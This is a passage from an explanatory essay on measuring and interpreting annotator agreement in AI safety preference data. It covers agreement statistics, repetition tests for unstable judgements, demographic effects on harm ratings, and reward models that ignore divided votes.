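Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. On a rating scale, it can weight a gap between 1 and 5 more heavily than a gap between 4 and 5. Weighted Cohen's kappa does the same for two annotators.

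The estimate of chance agreement matters when one annotator is stricter than another. If one calls every response safe and the other calls every response unsafe, Cohen's kappa is 0, because annotators with those habits would never agree by chance. Alpha pools both annotators' labels, half of which are "safe", so it estimates chance agreement at about 50% and is near −1. Alpha does not solve the problem of lopsided labels, and is 0.12 for the 100 responses above.

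A single figure for a group can also hide who disagrees with whom. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 across three automated safety evaluators and an accuracy measure. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, but the other two pairs of evaluators reached only 0.47 and 0.48.

### From agreement to accuracy

Turning agreement into an estimate of accuracy requires strong assumptions. Suppose that every pair has an intended judgement, that each of two annotators gives it with probability $p$, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

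$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators, which gives $p \approx 0.755$. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators gives $p \approx 0.84$. The equation also has a second solution, 0.245 in the 63% case, because two annotators who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right.

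The assumption of equal accuracy fits the Anthropic figure poorly, because that figure measures agreement between annotators and researchers. If the researchers' verdicts define the intended judgement, as they would under Coyne's extension account, the annotators' accuracy is 63%. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the annotators' accuracy is about 66%.

Pairs also vary in difficulty. Annotators who are always right on half the pairs and guess on the rest will agree on 75% of them and be right on 75%, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. As long as annotators are right more often than not, this variation makes the formula overestimate their accuracy.

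If the intended safety judgement favours one response in each pair, then whenever two annotators choose different responses, exactly one of them is right. At 63% agreement they split on 37% of pairs, so their average accuracy is at most 63 + 18.5 = 81.5%, whether or not their errors are independent. It could be as low as 18.5% if they were wrong every time they agreed. Low agreement therefore proves that some labels are wrong. Because annotators can agree on the wrong response, high agreement does not prove that the labels are right.

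Suppose that 30% of pairs contain a curt refusal and a more caring reply, and that the written policy favours the caring reply but every annotator chooses the refusal because it feels safer. They label all other pairs correctly. The annotators will then agree on every pair but be right on only 70%. If they also make independent mistakes on 10% of the other pairs, agreement falls to 87% and accuracy to 63%, while the formula gives an accuracy of 93%.

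Adding annotators helps only with mistakes they make independently. If each annotator is independently right 75.5% of the time, a majority of three is right about 85% of the time and a majority of five about 90%. If all annotators follow a shared intuition that is wrong on 30% of pairs, a majority of any size is right on 70%.

Some of Anthropic's disagreement seems to have been of the independent kind. The largest reward model, which the team trained on annotators' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, as would be expected if individual mistakes partly cancelled out in training. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was poor, because the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

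Agreement can stay high after correcting for chance even when annotators share only an intuition, such as a preference for refusals. Developers can show the two responses in random order, so that annotators choose "A" and "B" about equally often and chance agreement is near 50%. Two annotators who never read the responses properly and independently pick the refusal 90% of the time would then agree on 82% of pairs. Their kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.64, or "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb. If the developer recodes the same choices as "refusal" and "other", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa drops to 0. The same check works for any shortcut feature that differs between the responses, such as length, but the developer has to suspect the feature first.

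A more general precaution is to review some of the labels on which annotators agree. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse in each of 27,819 cases, and agreed on 85.5%. Adjudicators then reviewed all 4,032 disagreements, along with 932 cases in which the annotators agreed but a model's independent assessment differed. Reviewing those 932 cases, about 4% of the agreements, can catch mistakes that both annotators made, unless the model made them too.

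### Single ratings and pairwise choices

Developers often collect comparisons because they believe people choose between two responses more consistently than they score each one. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this belief on 720 items from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness.

The 33 annotators came from a graduate computer science course and had an hour's training. In one task they rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both responses and either picked the better one, saying whether it was a little or much better, or picked neither. Two people labelled each item, doing the two tasks at different times. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

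| Agreement between two annotators | Single ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa on which response is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one annotator had none | 86% | 81% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out preferences from the single ratings by comparing the two scores. Neither format has a consistent advantage. However, the researchers measured data quality by agreement, so the experiment doesn't show which format comes closer to an intended judgement. The figures also combine the helpfulness and harmlessness items.

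Their advice on filtering needs caution for the same reason. When they dropped the items with the widest disagreement, about a tenth of the data, weighted kappa on the scores rose to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for choices, and they describe the rest as high-quality data. But removing the items people disagree on raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are right. In safety data, it may also remove the borderline cases where a model most needs guidance.

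Annotators disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. The two sets of "ambiguous" items overlapped by only about 25%, and the amount of disagreement on an item in one format correlated at just 0.2 with the amount in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the two tasks may measure different things. They may be right, but with two annotators per item, one person's mistake can produce a wide gap. No group repeated the same task, so the study has no baseline for how much the sets would overlap if annotators were merely inconsistent.

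Developers who need to know whether the chosen response is acceptable can ask annotators for a separate safety rating. If people rate single responses about as consistently as they compare pairs, these ratings should be no noisier than the comparisons.

### Reported figures and the questions behind them

Published agreement figures are hard to compare, partly because researchers calculate them at different stages. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts classified outputs as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, discussed all ambiguous cases until they reached consensus, and then reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 on samples that had originally split them three ways. The figure shows how well the discussion worked, but is little guide to how often three people would agree without talking. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, uses the better procedure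 of calculating agreement between two experts who worked independently, before a third resolved their disputes.

Agreement also depends on which items are annotated. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on whether prompts are harmful, but the prompts were ones a strong safety classifier had got wrong. The labels were still useful despite this moderate agreement. When the researchers used them to replace the original labels from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, a classifier's average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

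Some summary figures make agreement between annotators look stronger than it is. *SHARD* (2026) had three crowdworkers compare responses in 50 pairs and reports that at least two of them agreed about helpfulness in 49 pairs. With three possible answers (A, B or tie), three people answering at random would produce such a majority 78% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48.

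*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI graders gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples. It suggests that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the data. This estimate extrapolates from AI graders to humans, so it is a reasonable guess at most.

Written guidelines may help annotators agree. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) sorted replies from Meta's Llama 2 models into six kinds, including answers, refusals and "harmful refusals", in which the reason for declining implies a prejudice. The researchers labelled the replies themselves. For the smallest Llama 2 model, they disagreed on about 8% of the replies they labelled before they had written guidelines and about 3% of those they labelled afterwards. If both annotators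 used the six labels in the proportions found in the final data, kappa rose from roughly 0.81 to 0.93. But the second set contained different replies, and the annotators had more practice by then, so the guidelines may not explain all of the improvement.

One dispute between the annotators shows how agreement can depend on who is on the team. A model wrote that a man named Tanaka was too busy with his job as a ninja to visit Lebanon. An annotator with an East Asian background marked this as harmful, while a North African annotator didn't. If both had missed the stereotype, the agreement rate would have been higher.

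The table lists these figures with the questions that annotators answered. It also includes *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), in which clinicians assessed chatbots' conversations with simulated users. The results from before 2025 describe earlier models and practices.

| Study | Question | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 (history) | Which output ranks higher overall? | Training annotators | About 73% |
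| Bai and colleagues, 2022 (history) | Which response is more helpful and honest? In the harmlessness task: which is more harmful? | Researchers against annotators | About 63% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Which of six kinds of reply is this? | The researchers | About 92% before guidelines, 97% after |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Which response is better, A, B or neither? | Graduate students | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 |
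| *GuardTrace-VL*, 2025 | Is this safe, potentially harmful or harmful? | Experts, after discussion | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 |
| *SHARD*, 2026 | Which response is more helpful, A, B or tie? | Crowdworkers | Kappa 0.48 |
| *Paved with True Intents*, 2026 | How harmful is this prompt? (four levels, reduced to two) | Human annotators | Kappa 0.55 |
| *Guarding with Judgment*, 2026 | Allow, warn, review or refuse? | Two annotators | 85.5% |
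| Bentley and colleagues, 2026 | Which of four ratings applies to each aspect of safety, according to 30 listed criteria? | Clinicians | Alpha 0.77 |
| Jafari and colleagues, 2026 | How does this reply score from 1 to 5 on each of eight factors? | Psychiatrists | Intraclass correlation 0.087–0.295 |

The intraclass correlation in the last row measures how reliable numerical ratings are. It is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters.

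### Narrower questions

Agreement in the table tends to be highest when annotators have to recognise something specific and lowest when they have to make an overall judgement. The studies differ in too many ways for this to prove much, but *PairPref* gave both kinds of task to the same two annotators. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a user's preference applied to a situation, with a kappa of 0.985. When they had to say which replies were acceptable, agreement on each reply fell to 87.7% and kappa to 0.728. They chose the same set of acceptable replies, out of four, in only 62% of situations.

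A developer can therefore raise agreement by asking an easier question, but may lose the part of the judgement that mattered. If the developer asks only whether the warm reply and the curt refusal withhold the dangerous information, every annotator will say yes to both. The labels won't show which reply is better, because nobody had to consider the user's distress.

High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the difficult cases. Chehbouni and colleagues' annotators disagreed 45 times about whether a refusal by the smallest model was harmful. These disagreements involved less than 1% of the model's 5,376 replies, so they barely affect the overall agreement rate. But the researchers ultimately classed only about 3% of the replies, or roughly 160, as harmful refusals, so agreement on the category of most interest was much weaker than the overall rate suggests.

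A narrow question doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, annotators saw the relevant safety rule and only had to say whether an item broke it. On responses written to be borderline, 72.6% of their individual answers matched the dataset's labels. A language model produced those labels, so some mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

The two clinical studies show most clearly what detailed criteria can and cannot achieve. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists shared a calibrated rubric but still agreed poorly, and they agreed least on suicide and self-harm. One of the eight factors had an alpha of −0.203. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on the five-point scale, and an average of their scores might not reflect any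 psychiatrist's view.

Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety. All three agreed on 74.7% of the 450 ratings. Their form listed concrete behaviours, such as asking at least one clear question about suicidal thoughts when needed. The clinicians also trained together, received feedback after every 30 conversations, and all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. The design also raised agreement a little, because a conversation that a clinician judged to contain no risk automatically received "not relevant" on four of the five aspects. The researchers planned a separate calculation to allow for this. The concrete criteria may account for only some of the large gap between the two studies.

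Psychiatrists who disagree about how directive a chatbot should be can still agree on whether it asked a question. Under Bentley and colleagues' criteria, failing to offer crisis resources when they are needed has high potential for harm, so the curt refusal would rate badly and the warm reply well. The people who wrote the criteria had already made that decision. An alpha of 0.77 is good evidence that clinicians can apply it consistently, but the people who write the policy, not a second annotator, have to judge whether it was right.

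## Unstable judgements and differing values

If annotators choose the warm reply over the curt refusal 75% of the time, three quarters of them may firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the refusal, or each annotator may waver and choose it 75% of the time. Two annotators will agree $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time in either case, so their agreement rate cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers can tell them apart by showing the same annotators the pair again. Those with firm views will always repeat their choice, while those who waver will repeat it only 62.5% of the time.

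Firm disagreement and wavering judgement need different remedies. If annotators hold firm but opposite views, the developer can find out whether they disagree about values or about what the guidelines mean. If annotators waver, they may have no settled judgement for a label to record.

### Whether annotators hold the judgement they report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have put great effort into combining annotators' preferences but very little into checking that annotators have any. They draw on sixty years of survey research, starting with Philip Converse's 1964 report that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers that were close to random. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a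 "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, but annotators who have to pick A or B don't have that option.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types, and propose tests that repeat an item, reword it or reorder it:

| Type of response | What the annotator does | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view, because the task requires an answer | Her answer changes when the same item comes back | Exclude it or give it less weight |
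| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Her answer changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the item, misunderstands the scale or rushes | Her answer changes with the order of the responses, or she praises an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a view she holds, though perhaps not firmly | Her answer survives repetition, rewording and reordering | Use it for training |

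The idea of constructed preferences comes from research on decision-making. People make different choices when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than when they hear of a "10% mortality rate", although the information is the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a constructed preference can be reasonable when, for example, someone chooses A in 75% of contexts and so has a weak preference for A. They are concerned about people who have no preference at all, and about choices that change because of things a model should not learn, such as which response was shown first.

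The repetition test is easy to apply to preference pairs. If an annotator guesses at random on a fraction $q$ of pairs and always gives the same answer on the rest, her repeated answers will match on $1 - q/2$ of all pairs. A match rate of 80% would then mean that she is guessing on 40% of them. If the written policy favours one response, one of her contradictory answers must be wrong, as when two annotators disagree.

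Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each annotator's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds \$250 to a \$5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to identify only the least consistent annotators. Someone whose true match rate is 80% could easily match on anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 repeats.

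### A consistent misreading passes every test

An annotator who takes "harmful" to mean any engagement with a dangerous subject will choose the curt refusal every time the developer repeats, rewords or reorders the pair. The tests compare her answers only with each other, so the developer would classify this choice as a genuine preference and train on it, even though the written policy favours the warm reply.

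Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. They recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and using differential item functioning analysis, a technique from test design for finding items that two groups answer differently even when their overall tendencies match. If two groups were equally strict in general but one was far more lenient towards refusals, they might well have different ideas of harm. The technique would not detect a misreading that everyone shared. For that, the developer needs gold labels from the people who wrote the policy.

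### Measuring instability

Most preference datasets cannot support these tests because nobody judges the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that come closer. In PRISM (2024), people from varied backgrounds scored chatbots' replies during conversations. PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be for an AI system to give a helpful, accurate answer to each of 150 prompts. Both datasets use scales that run up to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

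These figures probably overstate the instability. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM cases, but the replies differed in 70 of those, so some of the differences in score may have been justified. An appendix gives a much larger count for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, with 55% of 43,933 pairs of ratings inconsistent, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The rate in that larger count stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which suggests that something other than the prompt, perhaps the quality of the reply, produced many of the differences in score.

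The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. The researchers selected the pairs with a similarity threshold, and one researcher then judged only three of them equivalent. In the other four, the researcher expected one prompt to be more harmful. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. By the appendix's definitions, in 106 cases from these four pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researcher expected. These cases are still counted among the 240 "inconsistent" ones, so at least 44% of the 240 are people responding to a difference that the researcher also saw.

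The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 16.7% of their 281 cases, the annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

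Across the 91 people who rated both reactor prompts, the average was 79.6 for the first wording and 64.7 for the second, so the change moved ratings in a common direction. People may have been reacting to superficial wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe. But raising a reactor's power might also sound more like an engineering goal than ignoring its alarms does, so some annotators may have seen a difference in intent that the researcher missed. Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app had almost equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. These individual changes cancelled out, as they would if people were unsure or careless.

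Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs of prompts. Two people (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

For the repetition test, they took the 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They called this a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, which suggests she had not read it properly the first time.

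The 44 cases show that large reversals happen but not how often, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency and do not report how many identical items people scored consistently. The researchers classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this isn't an independent finding, because they used the type of content to classify the cases. Only four cases involved contested values, the kind of content most relevant to safety. The researchers also don't say whether the earlier conversation was the same each time an item was scored. One annotator scored the reply to a thank-you message at both 100 and 50, and she may have been thinking of how useful the preceding advice was.

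### Whether unstable annotators are more lenient

The paper's most consequential claim is that instability pushes harm labels in one direction. To support it, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They then calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from random sets of her ratings}}$$

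Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than annotators with above-median ratios did. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

This ratio may partly measure how well people distinguish degrees of harm. It doesn't test whether they rate repeated or reworded prompts consistently. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. An annotator who gives 10 to a mild privacy question and 90 to a request for help with stalking will have a higher variance than one who gives 85 to anything involving privacy.

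The scale may also produce some of the gap, because ratings near 100 have less room to vary. If an annotator's average is 50, the standard deviation of her ratings can be as high as 50, but if her average is 90, it cannot exceed 30. Dividing by the variance of her own ratings corrects for part of this, but not all of it if her ratings bunch near 100 in the most serious themes and spread out elsewhere. The 13-point gap is a real difference between two groups of annotators, but it isn't good evidence that people with stable judgements are stricter.

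The claim about majority verdicts has a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, however, restricting the panels to the more consistent half of the annotators, which is the effect of filtering, flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%). Restricting them to the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure probably comes from adding the two results, which gives 18.7%.

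Some verdicts would also flip if the researchers removed half the annotators at random, but they don't report that comparison. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, a majority of five randomly chosen people will call it harmless about 41% of the time. PluriHarms has many such prompts because its creators aimed to take 64% of the dataset's prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

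### The objection from inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation for all these results, which is that annotators sometimes don't pay attention. They say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, which random carelessness would not explain.

The PluriHarms data partly support this reply. Li and colleagues excluded eight of their 108 participants, who had failed at least one of three attention checks. The remaining 100 rated some clearly harmful prompts 92.0 on average and some clearly harmless ones 6.6, so as a group they were reading what they rated. But three checks are too few to catch occasional lapses among more than 150 ratings, and one lapse would be enough to produce a 100 and a 0. The argument from content is weaker, because the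 classification of the PRISM cases already relied on content. The 15-point shift in the reactor averages is better evidence against inattention, since careless mistakes would tend to affect both wordings equally. Inattention can't easily explain everything, but it may explain many of the most dramatic individual cases.

None of these results gives a rate for preference pairs. An annotator who scores a reply at 85 one day and 70 the next will still prefer it both times to one she scores at 40. PluriHarms participants also rated prompts without seeing any responses, and the researchers asked them to use their own values and judgement. Röttger and colleagues call this descriptive labelling. Detailed guidelines might have made the participants more consistent.

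### Steady disagreement and who the annotators are

People who each rate an item the same way every time may still disagree with one another. To study this disagreement, researchers need many ratings of each item and information about the raters. *DICES Dataset (2023)* introduced a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, with safety ratings from a large and demographically varied group. In one part, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. With that many ratings, a 60–40 split has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 22 points when five raters split three to two. Because each person rated many conversations, other researchers have also been able to fit models of individual annotators.

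A second part of DICES contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot, rated by 173 people in the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reproduces one of the questions, which asks whether the rater perceives the chatbot's last response as unsafe for any reason, including harmful content, bias and misinformation. Raters can answer "unsure". The ratings also cover violations of safety policy, one of five categories, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). DICES therefore records both what people perceive as unsafe and a judgement that depends on a rule.

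PluriHarms better shows how much raters' backgrounds matter. Li and colleagues started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from benign to unambiguously harmful. They selected 150 of these 62,612 versions, favouring borderline cases. Their 100 participants, all in the United States, answered questions about their demographics, moral views, values, empathy and experience of online abuse before rating all 150 prompts.

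The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in harm ratings they could explain statistically:

| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their combinations with one another | 6.9% |
| Prompt features and rater traits together | 30.7% |

People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Participants who were more educated, more liberal or male gave lower ratings. Men also gave lower ratings than women in the Google study of AI-generated images. Race, income and religion had no significant effect by themselves, but some of them made a small difference for particular harms, such as harm to children.

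Li and colleagues attribute the low figure for traits partly to the design, because most of the variation is between prompts. They are right, since a trait such as age is the same for all 150 of a person's ratings and, by itself, can only explain how strict she is overall. Traits might also have made people strict about some harms and lenient about others, but allowing for this left the explained share at about 30%, so most of the variation had some other source. An annotator's demographic group is therefore a poor predictor of how she will judge a given prompt.

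The unexplained variation could come from personal values that the questionnaires didn't measure, from passing moods or from mistakes. PluriHarms participants didn't rate identical prompts twice, so nobody can separate these causes directly. Indirect evidence suggests that some of the variation is stable. When the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's ratings for 50 other prompts were off by about 20 points on average. When given the group's average ratings instead, it was off by about 25. If people differed from the group only because of passing moods or mistakes, their own ratings would not have improved the predictions. Part of the improvement may reflect that some people use higher numbers than others, which is not a difference in values. That habit would matter less in preference pairs, where each person compares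 two responses by their own standard.

### Why people choose different responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement over preference pairs in two datasets built mostly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

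The researchers read a sample of pairs on which annotators disagreed and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences in length were the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%. In MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, safety contributed to 16%. In one example, a user asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, and one response lists some while the other explains that physical discipline isn't acceptable.

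In another 20% of the divided MultiPref pairs, both responses were refusals, as with the warm reply and the curt refusal. The researchers attributed only 5% of the divided pairs to a choice between complying and refusing. Annotators who agree that a model should withhold dangerous information can still disagree about how it should decline, so a policy that only covers when to refuse leaves this choice to intuition.

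Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. Their evidence is indirect. They looked at each pair and found a sensible reason why people might differ, but they had no repeated judgements and no record of what the annotators were thinking. Someone who chose a long response might have preferred the detail, or might have stopped reading halfway through the short one. Their "errors" category, which covers 14% and 24% of the divided pairs, refers to mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, rather than mistakes by annotators. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of these disagreements, which the study doesn't establish.

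### How reward models treat a split vote

When annotators disagree, developers commonly train on the majority's choice, so a three-to-two vote has the same effect as a five-to-zero vote. Training on every individual label keeps the proportions, but a standard reward model gives each response only one score. The best-fitting scores for two responses are therefore equal whether annotators have strong preferences but are evenly split, or are all indifferent.

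Reward models often don't give smaller score differences to pairs that annotators disagree on. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets. One HelpSteer2 model, which learned from averaged or majority labels, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a preference. The gap was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most annotators had called the pair a tie.

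The researchers also tested whether a small score difference could identify a divided pair. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agreed. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even when they had trained on every individual label. A language model trained on such scores is therefore pushed towards one side's preference just as hard where people are divided as where they agree.

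As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues gave each response a distribution of scores with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between two responses then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people judging similar responses similarly. During training, a difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. If the two means are equal and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, about 90% of annotators should report a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13% should report a tie, and about 62% should strongly prefer one of the responses. The model can therefore distinguish indifference from deep division among annotators.

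This raised AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without reducing the model's accuracy in predicting which response annotators preferred. Another version that predicts the distribution of annotators' scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models detect disagreement among annotators better than chance, but they would still miss many divided pairs and wrongly flag many others. Their predictions also don't show whether annotators disagree because of differing values, different readings of the guidelines or carelessness, since all three can produce the same votes.

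AI graders were just as decisive when annotators disagreed. One named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, this grader chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A model that refused whenever anyone saw a danger, as its developer intended, would lose most of these comparisons.

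### Disagreement as error and as information

When a developer wants annotators to apply a written policy, an annotator can sincerely disagree and still be wrong. She may believe that hitting a dog is good training. But if the policy forbids advice on physical punishment, she is wrong to prefer the response that gives it, no matter how firmly she believes this or how many people agree. Keeping her label alongside the others would teach the model that the rule is optional. On Coyne's extension account, the developer has no reason to keep it.

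By contrast, Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve *human label variation*, which is legitimate disagreement that arises because a task is ambiguous or people see it differently. In their view, this variation reflects the plurality of human values and is worth preserving for its own sake. They distinguish it from annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. They want developers to publish each annotator's labels and to recruit annotators as a survey would, with quotas for different parts of the population. The PluriHarms results suggest that quotas would capture only a small part of the variation, so publishing individual labels would be more useful.

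Those labels can be useful even to a developer who doesn't think disagreement is valuable in itself. If annotators are divided over most pairs of refusals but over few other pairs, the policy probably doesn't explain how to refuse. A majority vote would hide this and make the more popular intuition look like the rule. Some policies also depend on the minority's view. If a developer decides that the model should refuse whenever any annotator sees a serious danger, a vote of three to one in favour of complying should result in a refusal, but the majority label would train the model to comply.

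But keeping every dissenting judgement also keeps mistakes and guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that methods for representing diverse preferences assume that annotators have preferences to represent. A reward model that learns a wide distribution from people who were guessing will represent their guesses as a division of opinion. Xu and colleagues concede that separating legitimate variation from error is difficult in practice. Repeating items would help with part of this, because an annotator's dissent is only weak evidence of a conflict of values if she reverses her choice the second time. If she makes the same choice again, the developer still has to ask for her reasons, since she may share the policy's values but have misunderstood its terms.

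When a system must settle on one answer, Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts. Judges who cannot agree issue a single binding ruling by majority vote, and the court records the dissenting opinions, which judges can draw on in later cases. A developer could likewise train the model on one verdict per pair and keep the individual votes and reasons for whoever next revises the policy. The analogy is imperfect because a majority of judges decides the ruling, whereas the people who wrote a policy can overrule the annotators applying it, even when the annotators all agree.

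## Recovering the rule that the labels follow

If an annotator keeps choosing the curt refusal over the warm reply, the developer could ask her why, but collecting a reason for every label is expensive, and psychologists have found that people often explain their own decisions inaccurately. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* therefore proposes inferring the annotator's rule from her labels. If a simple rule reproduces most of her choices, the developer can compare it with the written policy.

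### A model of each annotator

The researchers from Harvard and Apple call their method Annotator Policy Models. "Policy" here means an annotator's implicit rules, which may differ from the developer's document. The method uses labels that mark single responses as safe or unsafe.

The researchers first had the language model GPT-4o read BeaverTails and list the words and phrases relevant to safety. They removed near-duplicates, grouped similar phrases and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. Software then compared each text with every concept and turned the text into a list of 483 digits, with a 1 for each concept present and a 0 for each one absent. The average text contained about ten concepts.

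The next step is to fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One option is a logistic regression in which no weight can be negative:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

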